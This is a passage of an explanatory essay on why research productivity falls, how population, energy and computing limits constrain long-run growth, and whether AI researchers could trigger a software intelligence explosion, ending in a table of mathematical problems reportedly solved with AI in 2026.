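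Neither result establishes that institutions caused the decline. To have caused it, institutions would need to have become steadily worse. Eminent scientists presumably discouraged newcomers in 1930 too, and a barrier that has always existed can't explain a falling trend. The possible gains from reform are also limited. If researchers spend half their time on applications, abolishing the paperwork would at most double their research time. That would be an excellent reform, but it would be far too small to offset the 41-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured for the American economy. Academic incentives are even less likely to explain the decline in chips, where companies do most of the research.

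The essay offers a different explanation for the decline at companies. Nordhaus estimated that firms capture only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and the internet may have made copying easier. If so, a firm's sales would grow less for each researcher even if its inventions were as good as before. This could explain part of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured in individual firms, but not the decline in the whole economy, where the benefits to competitors and customers also count.

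The essay also suggests that lead pollution may have damaged the abilities of people who grew up when it was at its worst. This explanation for declining research productivity is speculative, but if it is right, researchers born after rich countries phased out leaded petrol should do better than their predecessors, other things being equal.

### Do new fields and tools restore productivity?

Reform can't restore a field's easy ideas once they have been found, but researchers can move to fields where some remain. Works in Progress compares this to music, where progressive rock produces less original work than in the 1970s, but newer genres such as hyperpop have taken its place.

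Suppose one new field opens every decade, each starts with a productivity of 100, and productivity in each field then halves every decade. If all researchers move to the newest field as soon as it opens, they start every decade at 100. If they spread themselves evenly across all the fields, their average productivity falls to 39 when the fifth field opens and to 20 when the tenth does. To keep research productive, new fields therefore have to open often enough and start out productive enough, and researchers have to move into them.

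The other proposed causes of the decline make it harder for researchers to move between fields. Inventors who need a decade to master one subject will rarely start again in another, and newcomers hesitate to enter a field that an eminent scientist dominates. Funders could raise productivity by paying for people to retrain, even if every existing field kept getting harder.

New instruments can have a similar effect, but they often make only one step of the research cheaper. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and little more than $1,000 by 2015. Drug companies' productivity did not rise nearly as much, because they still had to find out which genes mattered, design drugs and test them on patients.

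New fields and tools have not made up for the decline in percentage terms, since research productivity also fell in the American economy as a whole. Whether they have done so in absolute terms depends on how one counts researchers. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that, after adjusting for researchers' ability, new fields and tools have roughly kept pace with the fishing out of easy ideas since 1960. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β implies that they have fallen well short, even with the same adjustment.

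## How long could progress last with limited people, energy and matter?

If ideas keep getting harder to find, technology can grow at a steady percentage rate only while research effort grows too. People, energy and matter all limit that effort. The world's population may start to fall within a few decades, but most of the physical limits are centuries or millennia away.

### Constant effort, slowing progress

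In the idea production function, steady growth in research effort leads to steady growth in technology. If n is the growth rate of research effort, the long-run growth rate of technology is

g = λn/β

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 (close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy) and research effort grows by 3% a year. Technology then grows by 1% a year. Effort doubles every 23 years and technology every 69, so effort has to grow eightfold each time technology doubles.

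If research effort stops growing, n is zero and so is g. But g is only the rate that growth approaches in the long run. With constant effort, technology follows

A = A₀ · (1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β)

where g₀ is its growth rate at the moment when effort stops growing. This formula has no ceiling, so technology eventually passes any level. Its percentage growth rate, g₀/(1 + β·g₀·t), falls towards zero. The table starts from growth of 1% a year, with β at 3.

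| Level of technology | Years since the previous doubling | Growth rate on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 233 | 0.125% |
| 4 | 1,867 | 0.016% |
| 8 | 14,933 | 0.002% |
| 16 | 119,467 | 0.0002% |

Each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before, because 2^3 is 8. Progress never ends, but after only two doublings, technology would improve by little more than 1% over an eighty-year lifetime.

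The slowdown depends heavily on β, since each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last. For computer chips, β is about 0.2, so each doubling takes only 1.15 times as long. If chip makers had kept research effort at its 1971 level, the formula implies about ten doublings by 2014 instead of more than twenty. Chips would still have improved a thousandfold, compared with the actual improvement of about three-million-fold.

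### What if the population shrinks?

Price and Lem expected the supply of scientists to stop growing, but neither paid much attention to the possibility that it would shrink. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) worked out that if the population falls by a constant percentage every year, knowledge and living standards approach a ceiling while the population shrinks towards zero. He calls this the Empty Planet result.

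The reason is easiest to see when λ is 1. A population that shrinks by 1% a year will do only as much research in its entire future as today's population could do in a hundred years. Its technology can therefore never pass the level that a constant population would reach in a century. If η is the yearly rate of decline, the ceiling is

A* = A₀ · (1 + β·g₀/(λ·η))^(1/β)

If β is 3 and income growth and population decline both start at 1% a year, income stalls at 1.59 times today's level. Even if ideas never got harder to find, it would stall at 2.7 times today's level. Jones also tries λ = 0.75, for which Bloom and colleagues' data imply a β of about 2, and income then stalls at about 1.9 times today's level. With a constant population, income would have no ceiling in any of these cases.

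Whether the world's population will shrink depends on fertility, which has fallen from about 5 births per woman in 1950 to 2.24, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the chance that the population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Its central projection is a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

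That may be too late. In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that world fertility had already fallen below the replacement level, the number of births that keeps a population constant in the long run. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Whether fertility has already crossed the replacement level is uncertain. In *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, Qazinform gives their estimates as a fertility rate of at most 2.19 and a replacement level of 2.20, a gap well within measurement error. The downward direction is much clearer, and the United Nations cut its projection of world population in 2100 from 11.2 billion in its 2015 edition to 10.2 billion in its 2024 edition.

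Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back up to replacement, and they name slow growth as a main consequence (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026).

But demographers expect a slower decline than Jones's 1%. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, describes projections to 2300. In the central projection, the population falls by 58% between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion, an average decline of 0.43% a year. If that rate continued forever, Jones's formula with β at 3 would put the ceiling at about twice the starting level. The other projections for 2300 range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion, depending mostly on what demographers assume about fertility.

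For the next few centuries, the share of people who do research may matter more than the size of the population. If one person in a hundred did research in a world of 4.2 billion, there would be 42 million researchers, almost five times as many as UNESCO counted in 2018. Jones doubts that better education can make up for a falling population. He told Stanford's business school, where he teaches, that one highly educated person could hardly replace a billion people. This is right as the population approaches zero, but it has little bearing on a world with half as many people as today.

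The decline may also reverse. Jones suggests that Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman, could eventually raise the average. But his model optimistically assumes that people never lose knowledge, whereas Tasmania's small, isolated population seems to have lost some of its technology over thousands of years.

In Jones's model, when people choose how many children to have, a society that adopts the best policy early enough can return to growth in both population and living standards. If it waits too long, even a planner who accounts for all the benefits of new ideas ends up with an empty planet.

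### Hanson's innovation pause

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has estimated how much innovation remains before such a decline. Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog, assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. The economy doubles every D years until the population peaks, and then halves every H years. A declining economy produces only a finite total, however long it lasts. A growing one would produce the same total in

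T = D · log₂(1 + H/D) years

Hanson sets D at 23.9 years, the average since 1980, and expects growth to turn into decline in about thirty years. Adding those thirty years to T gives the results below.

| Births per woman | The economy halves every | Innovation still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 years' worth |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 years' worth |

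A "year's worth" is the progress a year would bring if the economy had kept growing at its old rate. Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* predicts that the pause will last several centuries, until fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish have rebuilt the population.

"Pause" is too strong a word for the long decline in innovation that the model predicts. In Overcoming Bias' *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson writes that innovation "grinds to a halt", and a reader objects that it would only slow down. The reader is right about the next few generations. If the economy halves every 60 years, innovation still runs at half its peak rate after 60 years and at a tenth after 200. Hanson replies that each new period adds an ever smaller fraction to everything people have already done. That explains why the total is finite, but it still describes a gradual decline.

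His doubling time also includes population growth and the growth of poor countries adopting existing technology, so some of his remaining "innovation" is catching up. But his forecast doesn't apply if, before the decline goes too far, people build cheap AI that can do human work. Although he thought this would be difficult, several of the AGI forecasts from late 2026 give dates decades before his deadline.

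### 8,200 years of 2% growth

Holden Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if people or machines kept the world economy growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times as big as it is now. Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Even this overstates the matter within reach, because light crosses only a small part of the galaxy in 8,200 years.

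Faster growth would only reach the limit sooner. An economy that doubled every year would reach it in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month in about 20. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concludes that growth at today's pace is a brief period that must end in stagnation, collapse, or explosive growth that then reaches the same limits.

Economic value need not scale with matter. A good novel takes no more paper than a bad one, and a modern chip does far more than an old one made of the same amount of silicon. Karnofsky accepts this, and in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* he asks how much value each atom could support. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A year of such seconds would be worth about 300 million times as much. If every atom in the galaxy were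 a person having such a year, an economy growing at 2% a year would reach that total value in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times more valuable.

Karnofsky says this isn't a proof, because people could in principle come to value something that highly. But he asks why anyone should expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another hundred centuries. That is a strong answer to someone who relies on the trend alone, but a much weaker objection to shorter forecasts. Five hundred more years of 2% growth would multiply the economy by about 20,000, and the number of available atoms doesn't rule that out.

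In *Thermodynamics of long-run economic innovation and growth*, the atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett (2013) treats the world's wealth as tied in a fixed ratio to its energy use, which is almost the opposite of the view that value can detach from matter. Yearly output has grown faster than energy use. Energy use grew about 3.6-fold between 1964 and 2024, while Hanson's average doubling time of 20 years since 1961 implies that the world economy grew about eightfold. This comparison doesn't refute Garrett, because his ratio uses a broader measure of wealth than yearly output. Output per unit of energy more than doubled, but energy use still rose, so economies have only partly detached from physical resources.

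### How much energy could people use?

Limits on energy are firmer than limits on value because they don't depend on what people want. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates how long exponential growth in energy use would take to reach several of these limits, starting from today's 633 exajoules a year. The last column applies the paper's method to 2.1%, the average growth rate since 1964.

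| Limit | Multiple of present use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2.1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 8,600 | 910 | 420 |
| Waste heat makes the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water | 22,000 | 1,000 | 470 |
| The Sun's entire output | 2 × 10^13 | 3,060 | 1,430 |
| Expansion at the speed of light adds stars too slowly | about 10^18 to 10^19 | 4,360 | 1,930 |

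The second limit exists because all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. Energy from nuclear fusion or fossil fuels adds to the heat the Earth absorbs from the Sun, so the surface must warm until it radiates the extra heat away. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, found that 1% annual growth in energy use would make a planet like ours uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

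A reasonable limit on warming would be far below boiling. By the same physics, using about a hundred times as much energy as today from sources other than sunlight would warm the Earth by about 1 °C, even without feedbacks such as melting ice. At 2.1% annual growth, energy use would reach that level in a little over two centuries.

Nachtrieb and Smith also consider energy use growing by 15% a year, the recent rate for AI, which would lead to the boiling point within 67 years. That estimate is too early even if AI's energy use keeps growing at this rate, because by their figures AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. At 15% a year, it would need about four decades just to match today's total energy use.

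Moving industry into space would avoid the limits on Earth, and the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the planet. But this would allow only about a thousand more years of growth at 2.1% a year. Because growth compounds, even very large errors in the estimates hardly matter. If the Sun's output were ten times greater, growth at that rate would use up the extra energy in little more than a century.

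### How efficient can computers become?

Researchers could do more with a fixed supply of energy if their computers needed less of it. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that a modern computer needs about 10^−17 joules per switching operation, a few thousand times Landauer's minimum.

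Ordinary chips can't close all of that gap. A transistor working right at Landauer's limit would make too many errors, each calculation uses many transistors, and chips also spend energy charging the wires between them. Allowing for this, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way. Efficiency has been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take until the mid-2040s.

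This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second by then. Even at the estimated limit of 4.7 × 10^15 simple operations per joule, such a machine would need about 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Nobody could pay for that much electricity on an ordinary budget, however cheap the hardware became.

A different kind of computer might get around the limit. Landauer's principle applies only when a computer discards information. A standard AND gate does this, because its output often does not determine its inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that the only way past Landauer's limit is to use reversible operations, which keep enough information to recover their inputs. Ho and colleagues leave such machines out of their estimate because they would require substantially redesigned hardware. Markov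 (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that engineers have got around some earlier limits, so 200-fold is best understood as the room for improvement left in the present technology.

### Knowledge without economic growth

A cap on energy would eventually limit yearly output, unless people kept finding ways to get more value from each joule. It wouldn't limit the stock of knowledge in the same way, because a civilisation with a fixed supply of energy could support a constant research effort for as long as the supply lasted. As in the constant-effort case, technology would keep advancing while its percentage growth rate fell towards zero.

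Knowledge can also grow without adding much to output. In *Beyond the Plateau*, a 2025 essay about physical limits, Willems predicted that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would leave most technology unchanged, because engineers already build systems that assume it is true. The proof, which came in November 2026, was a great advance in mathematics whether or not it ever makes money.

Knowledge has physical limits of its own, because people and machines have to store and process it. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the matter in the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the big bang. *Universal Limits on Computation*, by Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, argues that any civilisation can gather only a finite amount of energy and matter, because the universe's expansion is speeding up and distant galaxies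 are moving permanently out of reach. The information a civilisation can ever process is therefore finite too. If the acceleration continues, the unbounded growth of knowledge that Deutsch hopes for is impossible.

These limits apply to the amount of information, which is a poor measure of its depth. The central equation of general relativity fits on one line, while a list of the position of every grain of sand on Earth would fill a vast number of books. A civilisation running out of storage could still have room for a better theory of physics.

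## Would AI researchers make progress accelerate or only delay the slowdown?

Forecasts of slowing growth usually assume that people do the research. If AI can do it, better software and cheaper chips will increase research effort by letting people run more AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if technology adds research effort faster than it makes new ideas harder to find. Otherwise AI only delays the slowdown, though possibly for a long time.

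### When technology supplies its own researchers

In the idea production function, a technology A grows at the rate δ · R^λ · A^(−β), where β expresses how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ how well researchers can work in parallel. Research effort, R, has so far depended mostly on how many people there are and how many of them do research. Suppose instead that it rises with technology:

R = R₀ · A^η

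If η (eta) is 1, doubling the technology doubles the research effort. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = δ · R₀^λ · A^(λη − β)

If λη is greater than β, the growth rate rises as technology improves. This is hyperbolic growth, so the formula reaches infinity on some date. If λη equals β, growth is exponential, and if λη is less than β, the growth rate falls towards zero. Economists combine the three numbers into a single return, r = λη/β, and ask whether it is above 1.

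The table shows the length in months of later doublings of technology if λ and β are both 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3rd | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 5th | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| 7th | 96 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 9th | 192 | 12 | 0.75 |

With r at 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of 41 months. With r at 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, so growth slows, but the first ten doublings still take only 75 years, compared with more than a thousand years if research effort stayed constant. AI researchers could therefore make a very large difference even if r is below 1.

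A model can easily produce an explosion by assuming one. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) assumes that people improve AI exponentially until it matches them. AI then takes over the work, and its rate of improvement is proportional to the square of its level. If AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months, it matches people after ten years and becomes infinite about two years later. Kendiukhov accepts that no real AI could be infinite. The more serious problem is that squaring the level amounts to assuming that λη exceeds β by 1, so the model describes what an explosion would look like but gives no reason to expect one.

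### Do diminishing returns rule out an explosion?

The computer scientist Toby Walsh expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway self-improvement would follow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) pointed out that an AI could improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below a fixed limit. If the first gain is 50% of its starting ability and each later gain is half the one before, its ability never doubles.

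Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose total has no limit. But the series grows too slowly to be a good model of an explosion. If ability grew this way and each generation of AI took a year to build the next, ability would take more than 12,000 years to reach ten times its starting level. If each generation worked faster in proportion to its ability, this would still take about 1,400 years.

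Neither series uses measurements of AI or accounts for how much each gain adds to the effort behind the next one. Diminishing returns alone don't settle whether AI researchers would make progress accelerate or only delay the slowdown, because growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, as long as λη is greater than β.

Walsh also objected that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale, since exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This is a good objection to many charts of AI progress, but it doesn't apply to r. If we measure technology by the square of A instead of A, both η and β halve, so r stays the same.

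Yampolskiy thought Walsh's best objection was a different one, that being good at a task is not the same as being good at improving your ability to do it. Walsh wrote that neural networks had become better at recognising speech but had not improved the methods for training neural networks, which people still had to work out. That was a fair description of AI in 2016, but AI now does some of this work. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI companies report faster research as a result.

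### AI that improves AI

AI research differs from most other research because its product can do AI research. If engineers make AI software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which can then improve the software again. This loop could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without extra chips or human researchers.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen to software progress once AI had fully taken over AI research. They compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research effort had grown. According to Tadepalli, this gave values of r from 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson concluded that an explosion was plausible.

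Their method relies on technology, A, growing at λn/β when research effort grows at a steady rate n. The efficiency of AI software is proportional to A^η, so it grows η times as fast as technology, at λη/β · n, or r · n. So r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5.

In the later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) put r at 1.2 and the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%. They also expected software progress to jump immediately to about eight times its 2020–2024 pace when AI takes over the research. That jump doesn't require r to be above 1. Whether r is above 1 determines only whether progress then speeds up further or slows down.

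*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that experts disagree because their data and models are flawed. The table gives some of the published estimates, as Tadepalli lists them.

| Data | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
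| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All but one of these ranges include 1, so the data don't establish whether progress would accelerate. The estimates of r may also be too high, because AI companies were adding chips as well as researchers while software was improving. If some of the improvement came from running more experiments on those chips, an estimate that counts only researchers overstates their contribution.

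### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects to the usual model for a different reason. In that model, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Neither is enough by itself. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but people still have to do the rest, and their speed eventually limits progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same amount of computing is spread across them, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

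Each kind of progress has its own return, and an explosion requires both returns to be above 1:

- efficiency return = λη/β
- capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here μ (mu) is how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another, with zero meaning not at all. The closer σ is to 1, the less the remaining human tasks hold back the other tasks, and the easier it is to meet the capability condition.

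Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI software has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

For capability, he uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires people. With σ at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45.

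Both estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only slightly above. With λ at 1, a return of 1.07 means each doubling of efficiency takes only about 4% less time than the one before, and the tenth still takes about two thirds as long as the first. Such growth would count as an explosion, but for a long time it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth.

The estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range.

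| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations are more useful for showing that the outcome depends most on how fast efficiency grows. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this growth differ by a factor of more than ten, and some of those he used cover different years from the data on research staff.

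The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which probably makes an explosion look too likely. It also leaves out factors that would make one more likely. It treats an AI with better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue as only more efficient, and it assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks. If AI took over every task, the capability condition would no longer apply, but efficiency would still have to improve fast enough. That happened in 56% of the simulations, so full automation would make less difference in this model than one might expect.

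### A century of progress in ten years

Science as a whole could speed up greatly without a software intelligence explosion, because scientists in every field could use AI researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Its conservative scenario starts when AI does as much research as all human researchers together. Each year after that, AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient and the computing available to run it doubles. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, without any feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement.

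They allow for both kinds of diminishing returns, using Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Their calculation has four steps:

1. **Ordinary progress.** If the number of human researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Over a century it improves about 3.5-fold.
2. **A tenfold faster pace.** Fitting that century into ten years requires growth of 12.5% a year. Because researchers duplicate one another's work, getting there at once takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 22 times the effort.
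3. **Keeping up the pace.** Ideas now get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that is a 29-fold increase.
4. **The total.** Multiplying the two increases gives roughly 620 times the original effort.

Ten million is far more than 620. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would bring over 300 years of progress in the decade. Solving the equation in continuous time gives about 280 years, still nearly three times what they need.

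Diminishing returns are severe in this calculation, since ten million times the effort makes progress only about thirty times as fast. Progress still speeds up this much only because AI adds so much effort. This is a good answer to the view that harder ideas alone would prevent an acceleration. The calculation is much less convincing for research that needs more than thought, because it treats AI's thinking as a full substitute for everything human researchers do, including laboratory work.

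### The slowest step sets the pace

Suppose a research project takes six months of thinking and six months of testing. If AI makes the thinking a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over six months, about half the original time. Even infinitely fast thinking would hardly shorten it further. Economists call such steps complements, or weak links, because a shortage of one limits what the others can achieve.

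The standard illustration of a weak link is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although thousands of other parts worked. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes another example from Charles Jones. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the people who use it are not 100 million times as productive. Research has weak links too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

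Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed such bottlenecks in a 2019 study of AI and growth. According to the summary in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), bottlenecks may limit the effect of AI, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks make up a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

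(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They assume that AI working at a computer could do half of all paid work, or about a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, infinite productivity in that third raises output by less than 20%. But the result is very sensitive to σ. Output rises by 50% if σ is 0.5, rises by almost 90% if it is 0.61 (the value Tadepalli uses for AI research), and more than triples if it is 0.75.

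The set of tasks that AI can do will change, and automation has mattered most when it spread to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. Better machines for the old tasks would have achieved little, which supports the idea of weak links. But they measured automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each year, a step they call "heroic". If automation was really half as fast as they measured, the estimated advantage of machines over people almost disappears for private business.

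They then simulate a future in which AI also automates research. If automation continues as it has in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

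Their equivalent of r, which also includes the effect of investing in more machines, is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. In the slow case, growth still reaches 19% a year in the distant future if people keep an ever smaller share of the tasks, but this is because the model's population grows by 1% a year forever. With a return below 1 and a constant population, growth would eventually fade, as it does without AI.

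*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, or bottlenecks. Many people who expect faster growth accept that bottlenecks exist but think AI will remove them sooner. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to a later version of Jones and Tonetti's study, whose fastest scenario it reports as 13% growth by 2040. The reply predicts at least 30%, on the grounds that automation will happen earlier.

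Jones and Tonetti's slow case is a reasonable forecast if AI spreads like earlier machines. But those machines usually needed a new design for each task, whereas a general AI model can take on many tasks at once. Tadepalli's high estimate for capability suggests that the share of tasks that need people could shrink quickly, at least in AI research.

### Chips, laboratories and waiting

Even if AI could do every thinking task in AI research, it would still need computing power for experiments. Researchers test many of their ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips could each run very few tests. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated in 2025 how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, and according to Tadepalli, their results range from not at all to quite well. If extra labour can't make up for the shortage at all, adding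 AI researchers is useless once the chips are fully occupied, and software progress can't keep accelerating without more chips.

AI researchers could partly get around this by choosing their experiments better. A person with an hour to plan an experiment may waste a week of computing on it, while an AI could put the equivalent of years of thought into the same decision. Nobody knows how much computing this would save, but it can't be more than people now waste.

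In other sciences the tests are physical. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that clinical trials and laboratory equipment would slow AI down, but they give three reasons to expect a century of progress in a decade anyway:

- Fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology need few physical tests, and fast progress there could raise the average even if particle physics stood still.
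- AI could reuse old data, replace some tests with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into designing the rest.
- Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, staffed first by people whom AI directs and later by robots.

The argument about averages works well for knowledge, because a new theorem adds to what people know even if medicine doesn't advance. It works less well for technology, because a new drug needs chemistry, manufacturing and trials, and progress in mathematics can't replace any of them.

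Better planning and more laboratories would produce more useful results, but they would do less to reduce the time spent waiting for them. Scientists can run a thousand five-year trials at once, but if each round of trials builds on the last, they can finish only two rounds in a decade. A field that needs ten such rounds will take fifty years unless AI can predict the results well enough to skip some rounds.

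MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a model in which researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel, so technology's growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Even if ideas don't get harder to find, ten million times the effort raises growth only from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

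The paper could have conceded more, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort rises steadily, growth averages about 10.6% a year, which gives only about 70 years of progress in ten years, or less if ideas get harder to find. Bottlenecks of this kind would refute the claim of a full century of progress in a decade, but not the claim that AI would greatly speed up research.

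### Would an explosion end in a higher plateau?

A software intelligence explosion would have to end, because software can't become more efficient without limit. As software approached the limit, further improvements would become harder to find and r would fall below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the limit is very far away. They estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as the human brain does, and that the best possible software would be much more efficient than the brain.

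Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, with further gains possible after that. But they think thirty years of AI progress in one year is unlikely, because it would take either a 10^30-fold gain in efficiency or a fundamentally new approach to AI.

After software improvements levelled off, research effort could still grow if people and robots built more chips and power stations, until it reached the physical limits on energy and computing. Scientific progress would then slow, as it does with a constant number of human researchers.

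In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, technology at the end of the decade is about 33 times its starting level and improving by about 50% a year. If research effort then stays constant, their equation implies that annual growth falls to about 4% after ten years and below the pre-AI rate of 1.25% after 33 years. By then technology has reached about 150 times its starting level, which would have taken roughly 400 years at the pre-AI rate.

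## Has AI made science more productive so far?

By December 2026, AI had done enough research to test some of these forecasts. Its record varies widely by field. In mathematics, it has settled famous problems in days or weeks. In biology and medicine, it has shortened the early steps of research, but clinical trials still take years. Across science, researchers who use AI publish far more papers, but it is unclear whether they make more discoveries.

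### Famous problems solved in days or weeks

In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once. Between September and late November, people used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The table lists five of the best known.

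| Problem | What the proof established | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | A fluid that starts at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time | 88 hours |
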